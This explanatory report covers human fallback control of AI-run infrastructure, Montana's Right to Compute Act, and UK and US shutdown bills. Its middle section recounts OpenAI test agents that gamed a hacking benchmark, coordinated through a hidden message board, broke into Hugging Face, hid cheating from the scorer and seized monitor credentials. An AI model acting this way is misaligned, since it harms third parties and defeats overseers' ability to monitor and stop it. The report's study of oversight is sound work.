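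Critics doubt that this is money well spent. Cris Thomas of Tenable, a security company, told E&E News that going back to manual controls at the expense of better cyberdefence would be "a step backward". He would rather companies wrote safer code and fixed known weaknesses. That would help against hackers, but it would help less with AI, because a company that installs an AI controller gives it access to the system.

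In a 2015 paper that E&E News describes, grid security specialists Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman suggested a compromise in which only the most important equipment would have people and non-programmable backup controls. One of them remembered a man called Fred who used to sleep at a substation and change a setting when told to. The industry might need to hire more people like him. According to Senator Heinrich's office, Ukraine's experience also helped inspire the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, a bill for a two-year programme in which national laboratories would test such "retro" technology. Utility Dive adds that it would cover procedures controlled by human operators.

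Drills also have drawbacks. While the AI is off, the plant will probably run less efficiently, and people who are out of practice may make mistakes the AI would have avoided. On a grid, a technician who closes the wrong breaker can kill a colleague repairing the line. When a reader of the fallback proposal asked whether each extra drill would be worthwhile, the author replied that the answer would probably vary a good deal by sector.

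A drill can also give false confidence. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, use "irony" for a solution that makes a problem worse, and apply Bainbridge's idea to training and written procedures as well as to machines. Staff who practise the same drill every year may become very good at it but remain unprepared for a different attack. SANS and E-ISAC advise companies to practise against varied scenarios because the next attackers will do something else.

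Companies can reduce these risks by starting in a simulator and then switching one district, or one unit of a plant, to manual operation on a mild day. Simulators are safe and cheap, but they contain only the faults their designers thought of. The Ukrainian companies would not have learned from a simulator that their converters were beyond repair, or that the telephone server would fail at the same time as the screens. A live drill in one district will also miss some problems, but it requires staff to carry out practical tasks, such as finding the keys to the substation.

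## A duty to return infrastructure to human control: Montana's law of 2025

In January 2025 a Montana state senator proposed a bill requiring anyone who let AI run a power station, dam or water plant to be able to take back control and run it without the AI. The governor signed the bill in April, but the final version did not include that duty. Several accounts still describe the duty as part of the law.

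The senator was Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican, and the bill was the Right to Compute Act. The act mainly limits how far government can restrict people's ownership and use of computers, so its duty on AI-run infrastructure was an exception. According to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*, the bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank on whose board Zolnikov sits.

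### The same section before and after

As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) applied to "deployers", meaning any person or organisation that uses an AI system. If the AI controlled critical infrastructure, the deployer had to be able to "disable the artificial intelligence system's control" and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". The enacted version, section 2-10-205 of the Montana Code Annotated, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires a risk management policy.

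| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any machine-learning system that wholly or partly controls the facility | Only "critical" AI, with many exceptions |
| Ability to take control back | Required | Not mentioned |
| Plan for running without the AI | Required, with a fallback and redundancy | Not mentioned |
| What the deployer does with the policy | Implements it, reviews it every year and tests it | Develops it after deploying the AI |
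| Disruption caused by a full shutdown | Deployer must consider it | Not mentioned |

The law as enacted requires the policy to be "reasonable" and to consider published standards. The deployer can choose the AI risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an international standard that the law calls "ISO/IEC 4200", or another recognised framework. "ISO/IEC 4200" is almost certainly a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI. NIST's framework recommends having ways to override or deactivate an AI system that does not work as intended, but a deployer could consider that advice, decide against it and still comply. A plan that the deployer has already written to meet federal requirements also counts.

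The law sets no deadline for writing the policy, so an AI could run a dam for some time before anyone wrote down what to do if it failed. Neither version names an agency to check on deployers or sets a penalty for those who do nothing.

### Who took the duty out

At Zolnikov's request, Jason Mohr drafted an amendment, held in the Montana Legislature's records, that replaces the whole duty to return infrastructure to human control with the risk management policy. LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025), a record of the bill's progress, shows that the Senate's energy and technology committee passed the amended bill by 13 votes to none on 25 February.

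Neither chamber held a floor vote on the original duty, because the committee had already removed it from the bill. The Senate passed the bill 50–0 on 1 March. In the House, every Republican supported it and all but three of the Democrats who voted opposed it (Olness and Dietrich, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025). These votes are therefore not evidence of what legislators thought about switching off AI.

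The amendment includes no reason for the change. When the Senate debated the bill three days later, Zolnikov described his general approach as "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way", according to the Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*. He also wanted to avoid excluding small innovators. Cost may have been a reason, since a duty to keep spare equipment and trained staff would burden small operators most, but he might equally have thought the wording too vague or faced objections from industry.

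### The shutdown mechanism that is not in the law

Two news reports described the measure in terms that fit the January bill. On 24 March, almost four weeks after the committee vote, Desroches (2025) told public radio listeners in *Montana lawmakers consider regulations for artificial intelligence* that the bill set up ways to return a critical AI system to human control in an emergency. After the governor signed it, *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act* (westernmt.news) listed "a shutdown mechanism" and mandatory annual reviews among the law's safeguards.

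MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) explains that legislators removed the shutdown requirement, but the change is easy to miss. LegiScan and the Capitol Tracker both still carry the title "Creating the Right to Compute Act and requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". This is only a label for tracking the bill, and the act's legal short title is "Right to Compute Act". The Capitol Tracker also has no proposed amendments on file, so a reader would not find the change there. Even the last page of the enacted text, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), prints the deleted words "shutdown capabilities" beside their replacement, apparently because the strikethrough was lost. Anyone who wants to know what the law requires has to read section 2-10-205 itself or an account such as MultiState's.

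### Which plants, and which AI?

The law takes its list of critical infrastructure from the Montana Code Annotated's rules on trespassing at oil, gas and other industrial sites. The list has 22 kinds of facility, including refineries, power plants and substations, water treatment works, chemical plants, dams, railway yards, prisons and military bases. It names neither hospitals nor data centres. If an AI controlled the gas turbines at a data centre, the turbines would probably count as an electric generating facility, but the building housing the computers would not.

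A trespass law is a sensible source for a list of sites that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But it omits most kinds of factory, including robot factories that might one day build more robot factories, so it is a poor guide to where AI could do harm by growing.

The second condition is harder to apply. The Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) classify an AI as critical if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but do not define that term. They exclude AI intended for "a narrow procedural task", for preparing an assessment that somebody else will make, or for detecting departures from an existing pattern of decisions. They also exclude systems that give users information or recommendations in ordinary language, as long as an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content.

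The law surely covers an AI that decides by itself when to open a dam's gates. It is less clear whether it covers one that adjusts a chemical plant's valves every few seconds, because no single adjustment matters much and the owner could call the whole job narrow and procedural. A chatbot that tells dispatchers which breakers to open may well be exempt, even if they always follow its advice. MultiState calls the requirement "pretty narrow". The original bill would have covered the first two systems because it applied to any machine-learning system that controlled the facility, but it too would have had trouble with an AI that only gave advice.

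### What the deleted duty would have meant at a water plant

Suppose a town's water plant lets an AI run the pumps that fill its water tower. Under the original bill, the plant would have needed some way to make the pumps ignore the AI, such as a manual mode on each pump. It would also have needed somebody on shift who could run the pumps, and a tested plan for keeping the water flowing. Testing matters because staff who never run the pumps lose the skill. The bill required an annual review but did not clearly specify how often to test.

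People could have taken control of the pumps from the AI without cutting off the water. This would not have stopped the AI itself, which could have kept running in a data centre and controlling other towns' pumps.

The bill left open how long "a reasonable amount of time" is, and also when to start and stop the clock. Say that the AI wrongly stops the pumps when the tower holds two hours' supply. With these invented figures, the staff take

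- 30 minutes to notice
- 10 minutes to decide to remove the AI
- 5 minutes to disconnect it
- 90 minutes to get the pumps running properly by hand.

The total is 135 minutes, so the tower is dry for 15 minutes. But the plant could truthfully report that it disabled the AI in five minutes, or that people were back in control 95 minutes after deciding to act, well under two hours. Only the time from the start of the fault to the return of steady pumping shows whether the town keeps its water.

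A single time limit for all 22 kinds of facility would be no better than "reasonable". A two-hour limit would be far too long for a power station and needlessly strict for many mines. "Reasonable" could work if each operator had to declare in advance how long a malfunction can safely last, measure that time from the start of the fault, and show in a drill that its staff can take control before it runs out. Without such a rule, a court would probably have been the first to decide what the word means, after an accident.

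The bill also did not require the shutdown mechanism to work independently of the AI. It required a "capability", and an off button on the AI's own control screen might have met that requirement. The bill gave this capability to the operator alone, and a state official who thought the AI dangerous could not have used it or ordered the plant to use it.

Pluribus News reports that in the same session, both chambers of Montana's legislature unanimously passed a bill against remotely activating a "kill switch" in a car or electronic device without a court order or warrant, because legislators worried about companies misusing such switches. A duty that left a plant's shutdown switch on site, under the control of the people who run the plant, was compatible with that worry.

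### Advice in place of a duty

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies abroad published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance covers much of what Montana had dropped, with advice on human oversight of the AI, designing systems to fail safely and being able to bypass the AI.

At the water plant, oversight could mean someone regularly compares the AI's readings with a gauge on the tower that the AI cannot alter. Fail-safe design could mean that if the AI's commands stop arriving or make no sense, the pumps return to a simple automatic rule, such as filling the tower whenever it is less than half full. That rule would save the town in the example above, because nobody would have to notice anything within two hours. The original Montana bill required a fallback but did not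 say it should start automatically. A bypass would let the plant's older controls, or its staff, run the pumps with the AI disconnected.

Operators can ignore the guidance. If it counts as a "recognized risk management framework", a company in Montana could base its risk management policy on it and would then have a plan much like the one in Zolnikov's first draft. A policy with no bypass at all could also comply with section 2-10-205.

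### What other states copied

Other right-to-compute measures started from Montana's amended text or something weaker. Arizona's HB 2342, which became law the same month as Montana's, only stops local governments from restricting people's use of computing power at home, according to MultiState. A constitutional amendment proposed in New Hampshire had made less progress by then. In the summer of 2025, Ohio legislators introduced a bill that pairs the right to compute with "risk management for AI in critical infrastructure", in the words of the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*.

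The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for state legislators, seems to have dropped even the requirement for a risk management policy. Montana's act follows the right to compute with a section on infrastructure, but ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* goes directly to the section on federal law. The policy appears only in a definition, as an example of something a state may have a strong enough reason to require. A state that passed the model as written would allow such a rule without making one. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, says that a 2026 bill in New Hampshire builds on this model. Morabito, ALEC's senior director for policy, told New Hampshire's legislators that the right would still let the state monitor risk management at critical facilities. He was describing a power to review companies' plans, which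 is very different from a duty to be able to return a facility to human control.

These laws could also make the deleted duty harder to bring back. *Right to compute* (2025), in the Montana Code Annotated, requires any restriction on private computing to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. MultiState calls this strict scrutiny, the toughest standard American courts use, with the burden of proof on the government. Zolnikov's first draft listed, as one such interest, the ability to shut down AI-run infrastructure and return it to human control. His amendment replaced it with the development of a risk management policy. The list of interests is open-ended, so a state agency or county could still argue that public safety justifies requiring a working bypass. But it would have to persuade a court that this interest is compelling, whereas the January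 bill listed it as one.

The legislature has more freedom because it can amend its own statute. It claimed in the act that the right to compute follows from the Montana constitution's protection of property and free expression. A company could use that claim to challenge a new duty, but judges need not accept it. The legislature normally meets only every other year, so its next regular chance to restore the sentence is in 2027.

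## A switch nobody knew to use: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

The duty that Montana dropped assumed operators would know when to take control back from an AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents on its own computers and could have stopped them at any time. It began stopping them on 19 July, eight days after they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were the attackers until 20 July.

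### A test that some agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it left out many of the safeguards in the versions customers use. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

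According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They shared what they had learned by leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the unsolved 198. An unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent carried out most of the attack.

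Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July, about 700 of which joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Hugging Face thinks the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. The researchers think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not built that check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

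On either reading, hundreds of agents broke into another company over a test score, not to prepare for a takeover. This supports the claim that losing the ability to stop AI is dangerous whatever the AI's purpose.

The researchers' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's response, so the explanation of why its staff did not act sooner comes only from OpenAI. Nobody outside the company has published a check of that explanation.

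### Who could have stopped the agents?

The following sequence comes from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who could have stopped the agents | Why they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | Staff running the training | Nobody seems to have seen the note |
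| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team sees this and the message board | That team or its managers | OpenAI has not explained |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to an ExploitGym run | The on-call staff | They advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken over Artifactory, and takes it offline | The leaders of the response | They did not understand the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July |
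| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI | It did not know about the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown AI system has attacked it | OpenAI | It did not connect the attack with its own agents |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI | It did stop them |

OpenAI has not said which team saw the activity in late May, whom that team told, or whether the team had the authority to end a training run. The company admits that weaknesses in how it passed on early warnings contributed to the incident.

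By 27 June the responders had worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were passing messages through Artifactory and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that ending the run was unnecessary, so somebody must have considered it. OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons, but they may have thought that agents taking a hacking test were bound to probe a network. An inspector at a robot factory also has difficulty recognizing dangerous activity, because it looks much like ordinary activity.

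OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests on 5 July, after the agents sent so much traffic to Artifactory that it crashed the night before. Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had used and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. This was a reasonable response to a break-in. But OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier message board was in use, and training had rewarded some of this behaviour, so deleting the messages did not remove what the model had learned. Its agents had a new message board working less than 63 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

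The attack on Hugging Face therefore followed a decision to restart. OpenAI describes repairing the software before testing resumed, but doesn't describe any check on whether the agents would try again. Anyone with the right to stop an AI also needs a rule for when it may start again. Deciding to restart may be harder than deciding to stop, because by then the visible fault is gone and people want to get back to work.

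Some of the agents recognised the problem before any person did. They read the board, judged the attack unethical and left. OpenAI does not report that any of them alerted staff. It is now training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible, though asking would help only if a person read the request.

The agents tried to hide their cheating, mainly from the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found falsified commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use, and that it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The two findings may concern different records. The agents wrote out their plans in their reasoning. OpenAI already had software to monitor such reasoning but was not using it on these tests.

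### How OpenAI found out

When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know which company's model had carried it out. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had found that the company's agents had taken over an internal service. The connection between the two incidents looks more obvious in hindsight than it would have then, since anyone could have built such an attacker from a freely available model.

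Each company had part of the evidence. OpenAI had its agents' files, and Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the internet address of OpenAI's Artifactory. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials it had found among those files. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

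Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The public could not rule out a Chinese model for five days after Hugging Face's announcement, until OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. A government that wanted to order a shutdown during those days would not have known whom to order.

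### From the first message to the last copy

The dates allow a rough calculation of the delays.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First message on the board, 12 May | An OpenAI team sees the activity, about 26 May | 14 days |
| That sighting | Agents first obtain secrets from Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | 46 days |
| First security alert, 27 June | The same | 14 days |
| Agents first obtain those secrets | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 19 July | 8 days 13 hours |
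| Agents first obtain those secrets | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack, 20 July | About 9 days |
| Security alert, 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI makes the connection | It shuts down a version of the model it had missed, 29 July | 9 days |

The date of the first harm is debatable. On 9 July, agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI began stopping them more than ten days later. But on 26 May, agents in a separate run had already used other people's exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face. That was also unauthorised, though it did much less damage, and OpenAI has found no link between it and the July attack.

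OpenAI began stopping the tests before it knew about Hugging Face, because the harm to its own systems was reason enough. But if it had recognised its agents in the announcement of 16 July, it could have stopped them three days sooner.

Those days were damaging because the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. In just the five and a half hours between the last alert and the first stops, they read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of a group of research computers. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm less than three hours before. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool. But a monitor is only partly independent of agents that can get its credentials, and OpenAI was fortunate that the tool raised the alarm before the agents got them.

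OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI improved the monitoring after seeing what the agents had done, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar attack.

Somebody would also have had to act on an earlier alert, and nobody acted on the one of 27 June. The 30-minute rule that OpenAI has since adopted is an improvement, because doubt now leads to a stop. But the on-call staff in June may have had no doubt, and a responder who is confident that agents that leave each other notes are harmless could still dismiss the alarm.

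As of late August, OpenAI was therefore also developing a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert, and tools to halt all tests of one kind across the company. In July its staff were able to stop the tests, but apparently not with a single control that covered them all.

### What each company stopped

Hugging Face could shut the agents out but could not stop them from running. Its security systems raised several warnings during the attack, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's later report by the IT company noze. The systems ranked the warnings too low, so nobody saw the whole attack while it was happening. The agents spread through the network over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

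MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents rebuilt their access whenever Hugging Face closed one route. The company fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers, revoked credentials and cut off network access. Hugging Face recorded the last hostile action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about two and a half days after the agents first obtained its secrets.

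Hugging Face may not deserve all the credit for ending the attack. The number of hostile actions it recorded fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. But Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the researchers do not know. The attack might have weakened partly because OpenAI's tests were finishing anyway.

OpenAI's first public statement, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, said Hugging Face had "detected and contained" the agent. That was true only of Hugging Face's own systems. The agents that then took over OpenAI's research computers were still running because Hugging Face, which had noticed the attack, had no power to end it.

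Hugging Face also needed AI to work out what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded actions. AI models did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, and ran it on its own computers. Defenders who rely on an outside company's AI to investigate an attack may be unable to use it when they need it. They should choose and test a substitute in advance.

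OpenAI succeeded in stopping the agents at the source. Responders began ending ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, and by the next day they had blocked new ones. They deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and cut the test computers' outside connections. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away its weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives.

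Four days later, staff found another version from the same family, which had been doing a small amount of work, and shut it down too. The report that everything was off had therefore been wrong for six days. This happened within a single company that owned the model and had every reason to find all of it.

On 19 July, agents running on a different model found stored keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind from the July break-ins, and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. People who stop a group of agents therefore also have to remove what it left behind, or the next group may start with everything the first one stole.

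### Stopping on purpose

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped ExploitGym and immediately paused other research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume.

On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward) for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The halts were therefore partly a response to a danger that had not yet caused harm.

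eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* calls the pause narrower than the word implies. Smaller training runs went on, and so did some work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI said it restarted the largest run on 28 August. Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had evaded internet restrictions on 20 September, and that OpenAI stopped the run. OpenAI then paused all other tool-using training, testing and operation of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It seems not to have announced an end to the pause by early October.

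OpenAI has not said how much any of these halts cost. It wrote in August that securing its research computers had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though the figure varies a lot, and this extra computing continues after the pause ends.

The August halts show that a leading AI company could stop valuable work and was willing to. They are weaker evidence that owners will shut down a source of revenue, because OpenAI gave up time and perhaps future sales but kept selling its existing products. It also acted after the attack had become public, whereas in June, when only its own staff knew what the agents were doing, it let them continue. OpenAI itself chose what to pause and for how long, although the incident has since prompted a bill that would give the government a say in such decisions.

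In some laboratory experiments, models have interfered with instructions to shut them down, but researchers dispute whether this shows self-preservation or only persistence with a task under unclear instructions. OpenAI does not report that its agents tried to prevent it from ending their runs in July. At Hugging Face, however, they kept restoring their access because they needed it to pursue their goal, so an AI can evidently be hard to remove even when it is not trying to survive.

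### What this says about power plants and factories

OpenAI stopped its agents with software and nobody had to cut the power to a building, so the incident provides almost no evidence about breakers, backup generators or getting a crew to a site. It also shows little about the harm caused by stopping an essential service, because the public did not depend on ExploitGym and ending a run harmed nobody. If the same agents had been operating a water plant, OpenAI could have ended their runs just as easily, but the plant would then have needed people who could work the pumps.

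The incident does provide strong evidence that a physical switch is not enough. Before 19 July, even a reliable breaker would have made no difference, because nobody at OpenAI saw a reason to open it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents. Companies will then depend more on noticing an escape and stopping it.

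A grid company could easily be attacked, as Hugging Face was, by agents running in somebody else's data centre. It could disconnect its control system and send out crews, as the Ukrainian companies did, but the agents would keep running. A utility might be able to cut power to the data centre running them if it knew which one it was. In July the evidence first pointed to Modal, where the agents had taken over an application and used it to attack Hugging Face. Switching off the computers that hosted the application would have removed one of the agents' bases and interrupted other customers, but the agents would have kept running at OpenAI.

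The victim of such an attack needs a quick way to send its evidence to the companies that might be running the agents, and someone at each company who will check whether the agents are theirs. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection only because OpenAI happened to ask about the stolen credentials. An electricity company and an AI developer may never have spoken.

Physical facilities may be easier to watch in one respect, because operators soon notice when a pump stops or a breaker opens by itself, whereas the message board looked like a lot of oddly named folders. But these signs appear only once the damage has begun. An AI could prepare an attack on a plant entirely in software, just as these agents worked in software for days before they entered Hugging Face's servers.

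The timed drills proposed for AI-run plants would not have caught OpenAI's failure, because they begin with an announcement that the AI is being shut off. OpenAI's staff would probably have passed one. A harder drill would send the night shift an ambiguous alert like the one on 27 June, without telling them it was an exercise, and record whether they stopped anything.

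## Government power to order a shutdown: the British and American bills of 2026

OpenAI decided for itself when to end its agents' runs in July 2026, what to pause afterwards and when to start again. Legislators in two countries want their governments to be able to make such decisions in an emergency. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a shutdown power weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a member of the House of Lords revived the proposal afterwards. In the United States, the attack prompted a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Both proposals would give the government a legal right to order a shutdown because of what an AI is doing, which the Texas grid law does not.

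### What Sobel's clause would have allowed

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates Britain's rules on protecting the computer systems of essential services, and extends them to data centres. Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026) records Sobel telling MPs on 2 June that Britain "does not have the sovereign capability to pull the plug" if AI launched a dangerous attack or took over the country's data centres. His remedy was new clause 12, set out in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Eleven other MPs sponsored it, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, along with one independent.

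The clause would not have created the shutdown power directly. It would have let ministers write regulations giving the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister responsible, "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems running there. To use them, the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- A computer system covered by the rules has suffered a security or operational compromise.
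- An AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the AI was acting autonomously.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The regulations would also have required operators of data centres used for AI to install whatever equipment they needed to obey an order, keep a secure communication channel for the minister, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, operators could have restarted only once they had reported on the incident and taken measures to prevent another, though the clause does not specify who decides whether those measures are good enough. OpenAI had no such rule in July, when it repaired its software and resumed testing within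 two days.

Sobel told MPs that the duties would cost little because they would affect only a handful of data centres, some of which already had the equipment. But the bill defines an AI system as any machine that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or similar outputs. A spam filter meets this definition, so the duties could apply to most large data centres unless the regulations narrowed them.

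The safeguards are also weaker than Sobel described. He said that any operator who received an order could immediately ask the High Court for relief, but the text attaches that right to separate enforcement powers, which let officials close premises or turn off systems when they suspect an operator of breaking the rules. An operator that obeyed the original order would probably have to use ordinary judicial review, which seldom brings compensation. The clause makes it an offence to fail to meet the duties on equipment, communications, exercises and restarting. It doesn't expressly make it an offence to refuse a shutdown order, although the regulations could have added a duty to obey.

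The campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the clause. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claims that the clause could have put the first definition of superintelligence into law. But the clause uses the word only in a list of subjects for a six-monthly report to Parliament, and ministers would not have had to show that an AI was superintelligent before shutting it down.

### How an order would work

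Suppose AI agents running in a data centre outside London enter a regional electricity company's control system and start opening breakers. The company can see the breakers open, but somebody has to trace the agents to the data centre before the minister can order a shutdown. Such tracing took days in the Hugging Face case, even though the company running the agents was also investigating.

The clause becomes useful once the minister knows which building to stop. The three conditions are met because AI has compromised the electricity company's system and threatens a large blackout. The minister sends the order through the secure channel, and staff follow a practised procedure that includes disabling the generators and batteries. Within seven days, the minister must report to Parliament with reasons and try to arrange a debate in each House.

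The clause does not specify how quickly the staff must act, whether they should cut the network before the power, or whether the equipment must work independently of the AI. Regulations could settle these points and set a time limit on the order, which the clause also omits.

The minister would have to choose between closing the whole building and stopping only the AI. Closing the building would interrupt every other customer, as OVH pointed out after the Strasbourg fire, but stopping only the AI would depend more on software that the agents might have tampered with. The electricity company would also need crews who could work the breakers by hand, and the clause does not require it to have any.

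Sobel left these losses out of his comparison of costs. He cited the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, which disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and directly cost at least £32.7 million. He argued that one major attack by AI could cost far more than all the new equipment. That is a good argument for installing the equipment, but using it costs more, especially if the minister shuts down the wrong building.

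The cost of a shutdown affects how much evidence a minister should wait for. In an invented example, a shutdown costs £50 million and has a 50% chance of preventing an attack that would do £5 billion of damage. If the attack is certain to come, the shutdown saves £2.5 billion on average, so it is worth ordering when the probability of the attack exceeds 2%. If hospitals and tax offices depended on the same building and the shutdown cost £500 million, the minister should wait until the probability exceeded 20%. A court might well read "reasonable likelihood" as more than 2%, and the law would then forbid some cheap precautions. Duplicating important services elsewhere would lower the cost of a shutdown and so let ministers act on weaker evidence, if the law allowed it.

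### The minister's answer in June

MPs debated the clause on 16 June. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Sobel's Labour colleague Melanie Ward supported it, arguing that people must be able to switch off dangerous AI and that "currently we cannot". Labour MP Luke Myer also called for last-resort powers over data centres.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister who replied, said the bill already contained a suitable power. It would allow the Secretary of State to give directions to a regulated organisation if a compromise of its systems, or the threat of one, endangered national security. The directions could, for example, require the organisation to stop using an AI model and isolate it. Narayan called the power a backstop and said it was designed to be proportionate and to respect regulated organisations' need for stability.

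In one respect, Narayan's power is wider than the one Sobel wanted. The minister could use it when a compromise is threatened as well as when one has happened, and it requires a risk to national security but not a catastrophe.

It is less clear whom the minister could order. An electricity company is a regulated organisation, so the minister could tell it to stop using a model. The bill also covers data centres, but it may not cover the company that develops the model. The crossbench peer Baroness Kidron later proposed an amendment just to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service included chatbots and the models behind them.

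Narayan also did not mention any duty to prepare for such an order. A minister could have the legal right to order a data centre to isolate a model, then discover that nobody there had ever tried it. At Strasbourg, the shutdown was slow even after it had been agreed. The equipment and exercises Sobel proposed would have added more to the bill than the legal power he proposed.

Sobel did not ask for a vote, and Narayan agreed to meet him and Ward. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments on which the Commons voted, all on other subjects. All three failed. The bill passed its third reading without a division, so MPs held no recorded vote on the shutdown power.

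### The Lords version, after Hugging Face

By 14 August, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had proposed his own version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). He kept most of Sobel's text but extended the duties to "AI providers", meaning those who deploy AI on a substantial scale. He also specified the penalty for breaking the rules: up to two years in prison, a fine or both.

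A less visible change matters more for an incident like the one in July. Sobel's version required the AI that caused the emergency to be available to many people in Britain or to organisations running essential services, so ministers would have had no power to stop a disaster caused by a developer's unreleased model. Clement-Jones's version also covers an AI "operating from data centres", whoever uses it. Ministers could therefore have closed a data centre because of an unreleased model, like the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

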